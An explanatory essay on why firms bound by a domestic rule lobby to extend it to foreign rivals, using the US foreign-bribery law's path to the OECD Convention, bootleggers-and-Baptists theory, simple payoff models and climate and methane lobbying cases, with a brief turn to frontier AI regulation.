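# Why firms bound by domestic rules push to extend them to foreign competitors

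## What it means for a regulated firm to want its foreign rivals regulated

A government that regulates an industry can usually bind only the firms within its reach. If those firms sell abroad, they may lose business to foreign competitors not bound by the rule, and some ask their government to get other countries to adopt it. American companies did this over bribery. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 (FCPA) bans paying bribes to foreign officials to win business. Major US business groups spent the 1980s trying to weaken it and much of the 1990s campaigning for a treaty modelled on it. Gutterman (2012) traces this reversal in *Easier Done Than Said*. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development concluded the treaty (the OECD Convention) in 1997, and it requires its parties to make bribery of foreign officials a crime.

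Largely the same groups lobbied in both campaigns, including the Business Roundtable and the National Association of Manufacturers. Gutterman argues that once it was clear Congress would not gut the law, binding everyone else was the remaining way to compete on equal terms, so the groups' members need not have come to think worse of bribery. If so, a firm can campaign to spread a rule around the world without ever having wanted the rule.

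### The terms

A *unilateral rule* binds one country's firms but not their foreign competitors. The FCPA was such a rule for twenty years, because no other country had a law against bribing foreign officials, as Brewster (2017) notes in *Enforcing the FCPA*. A *bound firm* is one subject to the unilateral rule, such as an American manufacturer bidding for a foreign power station in 1985. An *unbound rival* is a competitor not subject to it, such as a German firm bidding for the same power station, which could deduct the bribe from its taxes.

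*Extension* means that other countries adopt a similar rule, whether by joining a treaty (the OECD Convention), by copying the original law, or under pressure such as a threat to shut out their exports.

A regulated firm can regain equal terms with its foreign rivals in two ways. *Levelling up* extends the rule to the rivals. *How foes become allies* (Vormedal and Meckling 2023) gives the example of German carmakers, who lobbied for a Europe-wide rule on the same emissions when Germany began to require catalytic converters in the 1980s. *Levelling down* repeals or relaxes the rule at home, as American exporters hoped to do when they backed a 1981 Senate bill to loosen the FCPA. Weak enforcement is also a form of levelling down, and it draws less attention because no legislator has to vote for it.

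Repealing a rule and extending it to foreign rivals both remove a regulated firm's cost disadvantage, but repeal leaves the firm better off. Suppose two companies can each build a machine for $100, and a rule adds $6 to one company's cost. Repeal puts both at $100, and extension puts both at $106. Neither has an advantage in either case, but under extension both companies keep paying to comply, and customers buy fewer machines at the higher price. On these numbers, the regulated firm should prefer repeal and settle for extension. Griffith and Lee (2019), in *Toward an Interest Group Theory of Foreign Anti-Corruption Laws*, find that American companies after 1977 preferred lax enforcement or outright repeal first and a level playing field second.

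Before a rule exists, companies can also argue against adopting it by pointing to foreign rivals it would not bind. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg went into his 2018 Senate testimony with talking points warning that breaking up the company would strengthen Chinese ones. Companies that want a rule extended to foreign rivals also point out that those rivals are free of it, so a complaint about foreign competition is not enough by itself to tell whether a company wants to extend regulation or avoid it.

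### Four motives for the same lobbying

The *level-playing-field motive* is a regulated firm's wish to have foreign competitors bound by the same rule, so that it stops losing business to them because of the rule. The motive depends on the difference between the firm's burden and its rivals', not on whether the rule does any good or how bad the original harm was. It therefore requires both a rule at home and competition from abroad. A regional electricity company with no foreign competitors lacks it, however much the rule costs. A firm with this motive would probably care a lot about which countries sign a treaty and whether they enforce it, and less about how strict the common standard is. Its enthusiasm for extending the rule would probably fade if repeal at home became possible.

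Three other motives can put the same company in the same hearing room with much the same testimony.

One motive is *profit from a substitute product*. A company that sells the replacement for a banned good gains from the ban, and gains more the further the ban extends. Critics have long suspected this of DuPont, the American chemical company that came to favour worldwide limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and spray propellants that destroy the ozone layer. Vormedal and Meckling cite a much older example, the large urban textile mills that supported England's Factory Act of 1833, which restricted child labour and working hours. Those mills were replacing water power with steam, while their smaller water-driven competitors still depended on children and long shifts. The mill owners wanted an advantage, whereas a firm with the level-playing-field motive wants to remove a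 handicap. The seller of a substitute should therefore care a good deal about how strict the rule is and how soon it takes effect, and it has reason to lobby even where no rule binds it yet. But a domestic rule often pushes a company to develop the substitute. The company then has both motives, and its public statements will fit either.

Companies may also support a rule to protect their reputation. Opposing a popular rule can lose them customers and goodwill, and endorsing it may do less harm. In the mid-1990s, European food retailers went from opposing import restrictions on genetically modified food to supporting them, because they feared for consumers' trust and their brands. Vormedal and Meckling call this kind of support "strategic": the company's preferred policy has no chance, so it endorses one it ranks low. They expect such support to turn back into opposition when political conditions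 change, and they look for companies that act differently in different places. For example, in the late 2000s Shell, BP and ConocoPhillips joined a coalition in favour of a US carbon market while staying in the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association that was working against it behind the scenes.

The last is *sincere concern about the harm*. The people who run the company think the conduct is wrong or dangerous, and they would accept a loss to see less of it. Vormedal and Meckling use "sincere" to mean nearly the opposite, support that matches a firm's material interest. One of their examples is Exelon, an electricity company that generated over 90 percent of its power from nuclear plants and supported a cap on carbon emissions from which it expected a net gain equal to 36 percent of its operating income. Their usage makes some sense, because a company is likely to keep supporting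 a rule it profits from, whatever anyone there feels about the climate.

Concern in the everyday sense is hard to establish from outside. The best evidence would be a company that kept to the standard where no rule applied and lost business as a result. Statements of principle are much weaker evidence, and even actions can be ambiguous. Brewster reports that General Electric, Boeing and Merck decided that anti-bribery policies were good business and sought stronger enforcement in the United States and abroad. They did much more than complain about German competitors, and some of their executives may have felt strongly about corruption. But "good business" is a profit motive, so this evidence is not enough to count the companies as moral campaigners.

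People within a company can also support the same policy for different reasons. An export manager who lost a contract, a lawyer who runs compliance and a chairman who dislikes paying bribes can all approve the same letter. In 1998, the chief executives of 35 corporations wrote to the Senate in support of the OECD Convention, asking for protection from "unfair and corrupt foreign competition". "Unfair" and "corrupt" appeal to different motives, and the phrase doesn't show which mattered more to the signatories.

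So the useful evidence is mostly whether a company changed its position when the rule arrived, a substitute became ready for sale, or a scandal broke, and which clauses it fought for once governments were drafting.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Coalitions of the principled and the self-interested are common in regulation. The American economist Bruce Yandle called them "bootleggers and Baptists" in a 1983 magazine article of that name, published while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. He recalls that, as an academic, he had believed regulators imposed absurdly costly rules because they didn't understand economics. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body, to review rules proposed by other agencies, and he expected to teach the regulators economics. Many of them already knew quite a bit. More surprisingly, people from the regulated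 industries did not always oppose the costly rules, and some worried that he might succeed in getting rid of them.

His explanation was that a well-made rule can protect an industry from competition while the public sees only its stated purpose. His example was the American South, where laws closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because their legal competitors were closed that day.

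Yandle sharpened his theory in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), arguing that lasting social regulation needs both groups. The Baptists give politicians a public reason to act, and the bootleggers provide money and influence. He added that bootleggers care about the details of a rule. They want a ban on legal *sales* on Sunday but have no use for a ban on Sunday *drinking*, which a Baptist might welcome. His favourite case from the 1970s was a 1977 American clean-air law that required costly scrubbers, which clean exhaust gas, at every new coal-fired power station, even those burning low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups were pleased, and so were interests tied to high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, because the rule removed much of the reason to buy cleaner coal from the West.

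A bound firm is an unusual kind of bootlegger. The bootlegger in the story profits because the law restrains somebody else, but the law restrains the bound firm itself. The firm is more like a bar owner who has to close on Sunday, loses customers to the next county, and petitions the state to close the bars there too. The bar owner probably fought the law when it was first proposed. DeSombre (1995), in *Baptists and Bootleggers for the Environment*, describes this sequence in a study of 13 American laws that use or threaten import restrictions to make other countries adopt conservation measures. Environmentalists and industry may fight over the domestic standard at first, but once it is in place, they join forces to extend it.

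DeSombre concludes that these laws are not simply a way for industry to gain protection from foreign competition. The sequence of events supports her conclusion, because companies looking for a pretext to keep out imports would have had little reason to resist the standard in the first place. Still, the companies in her account would be satisfied if foreign competitors either met the same costly standard or lost access to the American market. The second outcome would give the regulated companies an advantage at home, not just equal terms.

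The name implies a cynicism that the theory doesn't require. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that applies the idea to AI, says that such alliances "need not be cynical". In *Values and Interests*, a study of the international fight against corruption, Abbott and Snidal (2002) go further and argue that understanding how legal regimes develop requires considering both kinds of motive.

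### Why a firm's gain does not show that a rule is bad

Finding a bootlegger, a firm that backs a rule because it profits from it, does not show how the rule affects everyone else. That requires separate evidence. The economist George Stigler made the classic case for suspicion when he wrote that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly the industry's benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes him but adds that this does not make all regulation futile or malign.

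Weyerhaeuser, an American timber company, profited from rules that restricted its own logging. In the early 1990s it limited logging on 320,000 acres to comply with protections for the northern spotted owl. The same effort to protect the owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers. Lumber prices rose sharply, and the company's earnings for one quarter were 81 percent higher than a year earlier. Yandle presents this as a triumph for "bootleggers", his term for those who support a rule because they profit from it, but the earnings are not evidence of whether the owl needed the forest.

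The same dispute now arises in AI policy. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's lead adviser on AI, accuses the AI company Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that only it can easily meet. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, responds that big restaurant chains probably do find food-safety rules easier to comply with, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules than without them. The comparison gives a reason not to assume that a regulation is bad because a company gains from it. It is a weaker response to another of Sacks's objections, that an American regulator would handicap the United States against a China that will not adopt the same constraints, because San Francisco restaurants don't compete with restaurants in China.

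A firm's gain from a rule is a reason to read the rule's text more closely. The scrubber rule deserved suspicion because it required a particular device, when a limit on emissions would have let power companies achieve the same air quality at lower cost. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also appeals to the content of rules when he defends his company, pointing out that many of those it has favoured exempt smaller companies or less capable models. Anyone can check that claim against the bills without knowing his motives.

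As governments start to regulate the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), those companies will face competitors in countries with different rules or none. Would they push for an international agreement that also binds their rivals, or for relief from the rules at home?

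## How a rule in one country changes what firms ask for

Whether a regulated firm lobbies for a treaty or for repeal depends on how much it would earn under each outcome and how likely each campaign is to succeed. A small model with illustrative numbers shows the trade-off.

### Repeal or extension

A firm might earn 50 a year when no country has the rule, and 30 when only its own government adopts it. If the rule also bound its foreign rivals, the firm would earn 48. The cost of complying is therefore only 2 of the 20 lost. The other 18 comes from business that went to unbound rivals, and a firm with the level-playing-field motive wants to recover it.

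Suppose the firm can run only one campaign. If lobbying for repeal succeeds with probability *p*, the firm's expected earnings are 30 + 20*p*. If lobbying for extension succeeds with probability *q*, they are 30 + 18*q*. Extension is therefore the better campaign when *q* is more than about 1.11*p*. A firm that thinks repeal has a 50 percent chance should ask for a treaty only if it thinks the treaty has more than about a 56 percent chance. If the chance of repeal falls to 5 percent, a 6 percent chance of a treaty is enough.

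The firm can thus switch from one campaign to the other while its first choice stays the same. In the case of the FCPA, a fall in *p* alone could explain the switch. Vormedal and Meckling's theory includes a similar condition, that a policy reshapes what firms want if they cannot get it repealed. *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?* (Meckling 2015) also explains a firm's strategy by both the rule's effect on the firm and the regulatory pressure the firm perceives.

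Real firms can run both campaigns at once. If the two succeed or fail independently, adding the extension campaign to the repeal campaign is worth 18*q*(1 − *p*), which falls as repeal becomes more likely. The campaigns also interfere with each other, because foreign governments have little reason to copy a rule that the industry it governs is trying to abolish. A treaty can take many years, so an impatient firm would want a higher *q* than the formula gives.

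### When the payoffs change

Different circumstances change the numbers, and sometimes the choice.

| Situation | Expected gain from repeal campaign | Expected gain from extension campaign | Extension is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 20*p* | 18*q* | *q* > 1.11*p* |
| Lax enforcement at home | 5*p* | 3*q* | *q* > 1.67*p* |
| Rivals comply half the time | 20*p* | 9*q* | *q* > 2.22*p* |
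| Firm cannot recover its compliance costs | 18*p* | 18*q* | *q* > *p* |
| Firm sells a substitute | 20*p* | 30*q* | *q* > 0.67*p* |

Companies have little reason to want a treaty if their own government rarely enforces its rule, even if they complain about the rule a lot. Under lax enforcement, the firm might earn 45 instead of 30, and extending the rule would then add only 3. This matters most for whether the firm campaigns at all. If a campaign costs 2, the firm should pay for it in the basic case when a treaty has more than an 11 percent chance, but under lax enforcement the chance has to be above 67 percent.

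Rivals' governments may sign the treaty but not enforce it, so let *e* be the probability that the rivals comply. The gain from campaigning for extension becomes 18*qe*, so doubling the probability of compliance is worth as much to the firm as doubling the probability of a treaty.

Compliance costs can also be sunk. If the 2 in the basic case pays for equipment the firm has already bought and can't resell, repeal would return the firm only to 48. Extension would do the same, so the firm should push for whichever is more likely.

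Meckling and Trachtman (2023), in *The home state effect*, found that American companies that had already borne the costs of state climate policies were less opposed to a federal one. They studied which sides 159 large electricity companies took in the court fight over the Clean Power Plan, a 2015 federal rule to cut carbon dioxide from power stations. In states with weaker climate policies than the median, 27 percent of the companies went to court against the plan and 4 percent went to court for it. In states with stronger policies, 5 percent opposed it and 13 percent supported it. The plan generally required smaller cuts from states that had acted early, so companies there had less left to pay.

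Foreign or out-of-state rivals can't explain much of that gap, because most of these companies faced no competition from other states. Politics explains some of it. Meckling and Trachtman found that a state's voting record predicted better than its policies did whether companies joined national lobbying coalitions on climate.

The last row of the table shows a firm that has a product to replace the banned one, as critics suspected was true of DuPont. Suppose it would earn 60 under a universal rule. It would then gain 10 from that rule even if no country had a rule before, whereas the ordinary firm would lose 2.

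### Bribery as a prisoner's dilemma

In the model, the ordinary firm always does a little worse under a universal rule than under none. This may not be true of bribery, which Gutterman describes as a prisoner's dilemma, where each firm does best by bribing whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if none had bribed.

The figures below are again illustrative and follow her description. In each cell, the first number is what an efficient firm earns and the second is what a less efficient rival earns.

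| | Rival bribes | Rival does not bribe |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient firm bribes | 50, 20 | 70, 10 |
| Efficient firm does not bribe | 30, 40 | 60, 20 |

The efficient firm earns more by bribing whatever its rival does. It earns 50 instead of 30 if the rival bribes, and 70 instead of 60 if the rival doesn't. The rival also earns more by bribing in either case, so both firms bribe, and the efficient firm earns 50 while the rival earns 20. Their bribes largely cancel out, and competition between them pushes up the price of bribes. If neither could bribe, the efficient firm would win more often on price and quality and earn 60.

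An efficient company could therefore rank a universal ban first (60), no ban second (50), and a ban on itself alone last (30). It could fight the FCPA and campaign for the OECD Convention while always preferring that nobody bribe. It couldn't achieve that by refusing to bribe on its own, because it would lose 20 if its rival kept bribing.

The less efficient firm has no such reason to campaign. In a textbook prisoner's dilemma, both players would gain from mutual restraint, but Gutterman concludes only that the less efficient firm would be "no worse off" without bribes. It may be worse off, because she also writes that bribery may be such a firm's main source of advantage. If bribes win it even a few contracts it would otherwise lose, an effective ban makes it poorer. Bribery therefore seems likely to divide an industry, with companies that sell inferior products resisting a treaty.

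Gutterman points out that the contracts a national champion wins through bribery are easy to count, while the damage spreads across the world economy and much of it falls on poorer countries. A government that considers only its own country's gains and losses may therefore see no dilemma and decide that foreign bribery benefits the country.

### Rules that cost competitors more

Some companies support a costly rule at home mainly to gain an advantage over domestic competitors rather than foreign ones. Kennard argues in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020) that firms lobby for climate regulation when it will cost their competitors more than it costs them, since they can then take market share.

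Her leading example is aluminium, which takes a lot of electricity to make. In 2009 the US House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited national carbon emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Alcoa, an American aluminium producer with long-term contracts for clean hydroelectric power, was among the bill's most vocal supporters. Its competitor Noranda, which bought electricity from a company that generated nearly all of it from coal, threatened to move to Mexico if the bill became law. Both faced heavy foreign competition, as the United States imported around 60 percent of the primary aluminium it used.

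Kennard sets out the argument in a model with two companies that sell the same good. Each can offer campaign contributions to a policymaker, who then chooses how strict the rule will be. A rule of strictness *r* raises a company's cost per unit by *r*/*F*, where *F* is its "green capital", meaning anything that makes adjustment cheaper, such as newer machinery or a supply of clean power. The companies then decide how much to produce. Company 1's profit works out as

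(*α* + *rγ*)² / 9, where *γ* = 1/*F*₁ − 2/*F*₂ with the companies' places exchanged, that is, *γ* = 1/*F*₂ − 2/*F*₁,

and *α* stands for the size of the market. Profit rises with strictness only if *γ* is positive, which requires company 1 to have more than twice its competitor's green capital. The factor of two arises because an increase in a company's own costs reduces its sales by twice as much as an equal increase in its competitor's costs raises them. A slight advantage is not enough to make anyone lobby for regulation.

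Foreign competitors make it harder for a company to gain from a domestic rule. If *M* of the *N* companies in a market are domestic, a domestic company gains from the rule only if its green capital is at least *N*/(*M* − 1) times the harmonic mean of its domestic competitors' green capital. The harmonic mean is an average that gives extra weight to low values. With two domestic companies and no foreign ones, the multiple is 2. Adding two foreign companies raises it to 4. If all of a company's competitors are foreign, *M* − 1 is zero and no amount of green capital makes the rule profitable.

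By the same formula, extending the rule to all four companies would lower the multiple from 4 to 1⅓. A company with twice the green capital of each of the other three would do best under the worldwide rule, worse with no rule, and worst under the domestic rule. The efficient firm in the bribery example ranks the three the same way, and neither company needs to sell a new product to gain from extension.

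To test the argument, Kennard used lobbying disclosures and public statements to identify companies that had both lobbied on the 2009 bill and publicly backed it, and counted these as supporters. The full sample was 8,216 publicly traded American companies in 276 industries, but missing data reduced it to 2,722 in one version of the test and 531 in the other. To estimate what the bill would cost a company's competitors, she calculated the share of them in places with coal reserves or, in the smaller test, in places that relied heavily on coal for electricity.

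Companies whose competitors faced high costs were more likely to support the bill. An increase of one standard deviation in competitors' expected costs was associated with a rise of around 70 percent in the probability of support, from about 0.8 percent, the share of companies that lobbied for the bill, to roughly 1.4 percent. The coal dependence of a company's own location made no statistically significant difference. Kennard describes the results as purely correlational. They also use geography as a proxy for cost, which is imprecise for a company with plants in several states.

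Her evidence on foreign competition is weaker. The link between competitors' costs and support was steady across most industries but faded in roughly the fifth with the most imports. The model predicts this pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant.

It is also unclear whether the supporters meant it. Grumbach (2015), in *Polluting industries as climate protagonists*, objects that scholars who describe polluting companies as supporters of climate legislation have assumed that these companies prefer market-based regulation to the status quo. According to *A Snowball's Chance in Hell?* (Cambridge University Press), expected profit explains the oil majors' support better than deception does, because carbon pricing would help companies that sell natural gas take business from coal. Kennard's pattern fits the profit explanation somewhat better, since a company that was only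 pretending to support regulation would have no obvious reason to do so more when its competitors burned coal.

Alcoa stood to gain because the rule would burden some American producers more than others, even though it might lose business to foreign ones. Its position therefore isn't an example of the level-playing-field motive.

### What else a bound firm can do

A bound firm has quicker remedies than seeking a treaty. One is *relocation*, which Noranda threatened. Relocation works against rules that apply where goods are produced, but not against rules on what companies may sell in a market, which apply wherever the product was made. It also wouldn't have helped much against the FCPA, which applied to American companies and citizens, so an American manufacturer could move its factory to Mexico and still be prosecuted for a bribe.

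A company can also quietly break the rule or leave the market. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold include both options in their model of how companies respond to AI regulation, and give the example of Google and Meta, which left China rather than comply with its censorship laws. Leaving means giving up revenue, so it makes sense only where the market is small or the rule is very costly.

An *exemption* is often the best of these remedies for the company that gets one. It brings the firm close to the 50 it earned before the rule, and politicians find it easier to grant than a repeal because the rule stays on the books. The 2009 cap-and-trade bill had special provisions for industries that used a lot of energy and faced foreign competition. The European Union's emissions trading system, which requires companies to hold permits for the carbon they emit, has long given free permits to industries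 that might otherwise move production abroad.

*Border protection* makes imports bear a similar cost. Suppose that, of the 18 the firm lost to unbound rivals, 10 was in its home market and 8 was abroad. A charge on imports could restore the 10 and bring the firm to 40, but foreign customers would still buy from its rivals. The firm would still want the rule extended to those rivals, but it would gain only 8*q* from this.

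The European Union has such a charge on the carbon emitted in making certain imports, and it is meant to replace the free permits. Carbon Market Watch's *Climate hypocrisy* (2025) accuses European industries of celebrating the charge as the answer to their trade problems, then backing away as the end of free permits approached. The group campaigns on one side of this dispute, but the behaviour it describes fits the model. A firm earns about 50 with an exemption and 40 with border protection, so it would gladly add border protection to its exemption but has reason to resist giup the exemption in return.

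### Who pays for the campaign

A treaty that binds foreign rivals helps every firm already bound by the domestic rule, including those that did nothing to secure it. If there are ten firms like the one in the basic case, and a campaign that costs 12 raises the chance of a treaty by 20 percentage points, each firm's expected gain is 3.6 and their combined gain is 36, three times the cost. But no single firm would pay 12 to gain 3.6, and each would rather let the others pay, which is the free-rider problem. Repeal campaigns have the same problem, but a firm that lobbies for its own exemption keeps the whole benefit. We would therefore expect firms to ask for special treatment more often, and for treaties less often, than would be best for them as a group.

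Trade associations ease the problem by spreading the cost, and the big American business groups did so on both sides of the FCPA debate. But they can also keep their members quiet. For *Breaking ranks* (2025), Drahos interviewed executives and officials about American rules on methane, a greenhouse gas that leaks from oil and gas operations. One executive's company had privately favoured federal rules under President Obama but stayed silent in public because, the executive said, it wasn't going to "take on API", the American Petroleum Institute.

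The cost of lobbying can also keep firms that support regulation from asking for it. Kennard shows that if lobbying has a fixed cost and the policymaker cares only slightly about the issue, the company that would gain from regulation may not lobby, while its opponent still does. So when firms bound by a rule don't lobby to extend it to their rivals, that is poor evidence that they don't want it extended.

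### Asking for a global rule in order to delay a domestic one

A company that faces a proposed rule at home can say that the rule is sensible but should wait until other countries agree. It keeps earning 50 during the talks, and if they ever succeed, its earnings fall only to 48. Vormedal and Meckling note that a firm may try to stall the political process by proposing a policy it knows has no chance.

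Opponents can use the same argument against an existing rule. By the early 1980s, critics of the FCPA argued that a ban by one country was foolhardy and that the problem needed an international agreement. American business took what seems to be the same position in the 1990s, but the two differ in what would happen to the domestic rule if the talks failed. Gutterman reports that some lobbyists wanted the president to have the power to suspend the ban on bribery if OECD negotiations produced no agreement.

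On the basic numbers, that clause would have reversed the incentive. A company would have earned 48 if the treaty succeeded and 50 if it failed and the president suspended the ban, so it would have slightly preferred failure. Congress left the clause out, so if the treaty failed, the company would keep earning 30. A company efficient enough to earn 60 under a universal ban would have wanted the treaty either way, but with the clause, the negotiations would have lost the help of the other companies.

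### Signs of the level-playing-field motive

A company that wants to remove the disadvantage a domestic rule creates starts campaigning to extend the rule after becoming bound by it. This timing is easy to check, but it doesn't prove the motive, because a company seeking an advantage over its competitors can follow the same pattern. Xcel Energy, a Colorado electricity company, opposed a state renewable energy requirement in 2004 but was campaigning for a stricter one by 2007. According to Kennard, Xcel had discovered in the meantime that the requirement burdened its biggest competitors much more, because they ran older gas plants.

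If firms campaign to extend a rule because their foreign rivals aren't bound by it, exporters and companies that compete with imports should push harder than companies in the same industry that sell only in a sheltered home market. If the sheltered companies push just as hard, as some electricity companies did for the Clean Power Plan, sunk costs or local politics are a better explanation.

The firm's request is more revealing. A bound firm wants its rivals under the same rule, while Xcel and the seller of a substitute want a stricter one. Companies that work under many different rules may want a single standard so that they don't have to meet several. Dominion Energy, which runs pipelines across state lines, supported federal methane rules in 2019 partly because the states' rules varied so much. Lancieri and colleagues expect some companies to support international harmonisation for the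 same reason. Such a company might be satisfied with a weak common rule, and it would have the same reason to want a common rule even if all its competitors were already regulated.

The hardest test comes when *p* rises and repeal at home becomes possible. American oil and gas companies faced something like this test with the methane rules, which the Obama administration adopted in 2016, the Trump administration moved to scrap, and Congress and President Biden restored in 2021. Under Obama, no company had publicly supported federal regulation. When Trump took office, the industry's trade associations almost unanimously backed deregulation. One association official described the industry as saying "we can get out from under this".

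Twelve companies, however, publicly supported federal rules just as repeal became possible. The first were ExxonMobil, BP, Shell and Equinor. One official told Drahos that companies in states with their own methane rules saw a federal standard as "leveling the playing field" with competitors elsewhere. People from the companies denied that competitive advantage was a motive, and Drahos gives more weight to reputation. Investors were putting heavy pressure on the large companies, and leaks from badly run wells were damaging the reputation of all natural gas, including gas from companies that had fixed their own leaks. That would explain why these companies still supported federal rules when repeal was possible.

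When Biden won and the return of the rules looked certain, the American Petroleum Institute also endorsed federal regulation. Drahos says this was partly because it wanted "a seat at the table" while the government wrote the details. A rule that is unlikely to be repealed can therefore win support from companies that only want to soften a rule they can't stop, as well as from those that want it to bind their rivals. The two groups are likely to disagree once the drafting turns to how strictly the rule will apply to everyone.

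## From fighting the foreign bribery law to seeking a treaty, 1977 to 1999

The FCPA grew out of the Watergate scandal. Investigators looking into illegal corporate gifts to President Nixon's 1972 campaign found secret company funds, and some of the money in them had gone to officials abroad. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, offered lenient treatment to companies that came forward. More than 450 admitted to questionable or illegal payments totalling over $300 million, according to GAO's *Impact of Foreign Corrupt Practices Act on U.S. Business* (1981). (GAO, then the General Accounting Office, audits the government for Congress.)

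Some of the bribery cases had toppled or shaken governments. Lockheed, an aircraft maker that the US government had rescued from bankruptcy with a $250 million loan, had paid a Dutch prince and a Japanese prime minister. Randall (1997), in *Multilateralization of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, describes how the fruit company United Brands paid the president of Honduras $1.25 million for relief from a tax on banana exports. The president later lost power in a coup.

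The Senate voted 86 to 0 for a ban in September 1976, but the House adjourned before finishing its work. Congress took the bill up again the next year, and President Carter signed it in December 1977. Legislators knew that foreign companies would remain free to bribe and accepted that some American companies would lose contracts. Some seem to have expected the disadvantage to be brief. According to Brewster, several senators argued that passing the law would give the United States more leverage to obtain an international agreement. The Senate had unanimously called for anti-bribery rules in trade negotiations in 1975, two years before the ban became law.

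### What the law banned, and what foreign rivals could do

The FCPA bans giving anything of value, not just money, as a bribe to foreign officials, political parties, or candidates. The original law also prohibited paying a middleman if the company had "reason to know" he would pass on a bribe. This worried exporters, who often sold through local agents they couldn't fully supervise. The law exempted payments to officials whose duties were "essentially ministerial or clerical", so a company could still pay a customs clerk to process papers the clerk had to process anyway.

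A second part of the law required companies registered with the SEC to keep accurate books "in reasonable detail" and maintain internal controls over their money, so that they couldn't hide bribes in secret funds. Much of the later lobbying was about these accounting requirements, which applied even to companies with no foreign business.

Foreign rivals had far more freedom to bribe. Gutterman lists 12 OECD members, roughly half the total at the time, that let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income, among them France, Germany, Australia, Sweden and Switzerland. At a tax rate of 40 percent, a deductible bribe of $1 million would cost the company only $600,000. Brewster reports that some governments' embassy staff also helped companies work out which officials to bribe and arranged for "consultants" to deliver the money.

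### The campaign to weaken the law

Business groups objected that the law was vague, imposed American morals on other countries, and handed contracts to foreign companies. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, added that the law didn't reduce corruption abroad, since other companies would pay the bribes instead.

The Carter administration soon began to make concessions. In September 1978 Carter told the Justice Department, which enforces the law together with the SEC, to give companies guidance on what the law allowed. The department took 18 months to set up a procedure for reviewing proposed deals, and by January 1981 only five companies had used it. Companies feared that asking for a review would make them look guilty. Stanley Sporkin, the SEC's head of enforcement, opposed any guidelines, saying there were none for "rapists, muggers, and embezzlers" either.

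In 1979, a White House task force on obstacles to exports estimated in a draft report that the FCPA cost the United States $1 billion a year in lost trade, and it recommended severely weakening the law. After the draft leaked in June, officials at the SEC and the Justice Department blamed it on business lobbying, House Democrats attacked it, and the task force dropped its specific proposals.

The $1 billion figure deserves little weight. GAO noted that the task force had considered 14 obstacles to exports and could not measure the effect of each one separately. American exports had also risen since 1977, even in the areas where the task force thought the law had done the most damage. A Commerce Department official replied that a cheaper dollar explained the rise and that exports would have grown more without the law, which may be true but was not a measurement of the law's effect either.

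### What the 1981 survey found

GAO tried to get better evidence by sending a questionnaire to 250 companies drawn at random from the 1,000 largest American industrial firms, and 185 replied. It surveyed aircraft and construction companies separately because respondents thought the law hurt those industries most.

| Answer | Share | Companies answering |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with the accounting rules cost more than it was worth | about 55% | Respondents to the main survey |
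| The law had cost the company foreign business | over 30% | Respondents with foreign business |
| American companies could not compete with foreign rivals that bribed, other things equal | over 60% | Respondents to the main survey |
| An international agreement would strengthen American companies | over 50% | Respondents to the main survey |
| The law had hurt the company's foreign business | 54% | 28 aircraft and construction companies |

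Most respondents to the main survey said the law had little or no effect on their foreign business. About 42 percent of respondents from the 500 largest companies reported losses, compared with 25 percent from the next 500.

Later accounts have misreported these figures or the report's origin. Gutterman, relying on a newspaper report, writes that 55 percent of the companies opposed the accounting and anti-bribery provisions, or at least said that the provisions cost them business. That figure came from a question about the cost of accounting. A footnote in Rose-Ackerman and Hunt (2012), *Transparency and Business Advantage*, gives 30 percent as the share of all respondents that lost business, but GAO counted only respondents with business abroad. Brewster gives the figures correctly but says the Reagan administration commissioned the report. GAO started the review itself, and the SEC received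 a draft in December 1980, while Carter was still president.

In the corrected figures, many companies complained about bookkeeping and fewer about lost sales. The figures record only what companies believed, or wanted Congress to believe. Sales managers who lost contracts had an obvious reason to blame bribes, and their companies had an obvious reason to repeat the claim to Congress's auditors. When the SEC asked the public in 1980 how the bribery ban was affecting legitimate business, it got only 14 replies.

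It is also unclear how often the rivals were foreign. Multinational Monitor's *U.S. Companies Outbribe Each Other Overseas* (1982) reported on Justice Department data covering 54 investigations of alleged bribery since the law took effect. The department could assess the competition for the contracts in 35 of them. Judging by the headline, the magazine thought American companies were often bribing to beat one another. Where that was so, enforcing the FCPA would have been enough to equalise competition without a treaty.

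### The Chafee bill and the 1988 amendments

GAO's main requests were that Congress repeal the criminal penalties for bad bookkeeping, while keeping penalties for deliberate falsification, and press the president for an international agreement. It did not propose legalising any bribes.

Senator John Chafee, a Republican, introduced a more ambitious bill in 1981 with the Reagan administration's support. He proposed to drop the "reason to know" test, relax the accounting rules so that companies had to record only "material" information, and take enforcement away from the SEC. A large company could then have left even a large bribe out of its accounts, because the sum might be immaterial next to its revenue. Senator William Proxmire, who had sponsored the original law, called the bill "a slug through the heart of the FCPA". Harold Williams, a former SEC chairman, said he would rather see Congress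 repeal the bribery ban openly.

The same bill also called for the president to seek international agreements on corrupt payments. Its text, reprinted in a law journal as *Appendix II* (1982), includes a finding that the problem "demands an international approach". A company could therefore support the Chafee bill and truthfully claim to favour a treaty. Early statements in favour of a treaty are poor evidence of what companies wanted most, since the same people were asking Congress to make the existing ban much harder to enforce. An executive of Ingersoll-Rand, a machinery maker, testified for the bill on behalf of the National Association of Manufacturers and asked Congress to let the president suspend the ban on bribery altogether.

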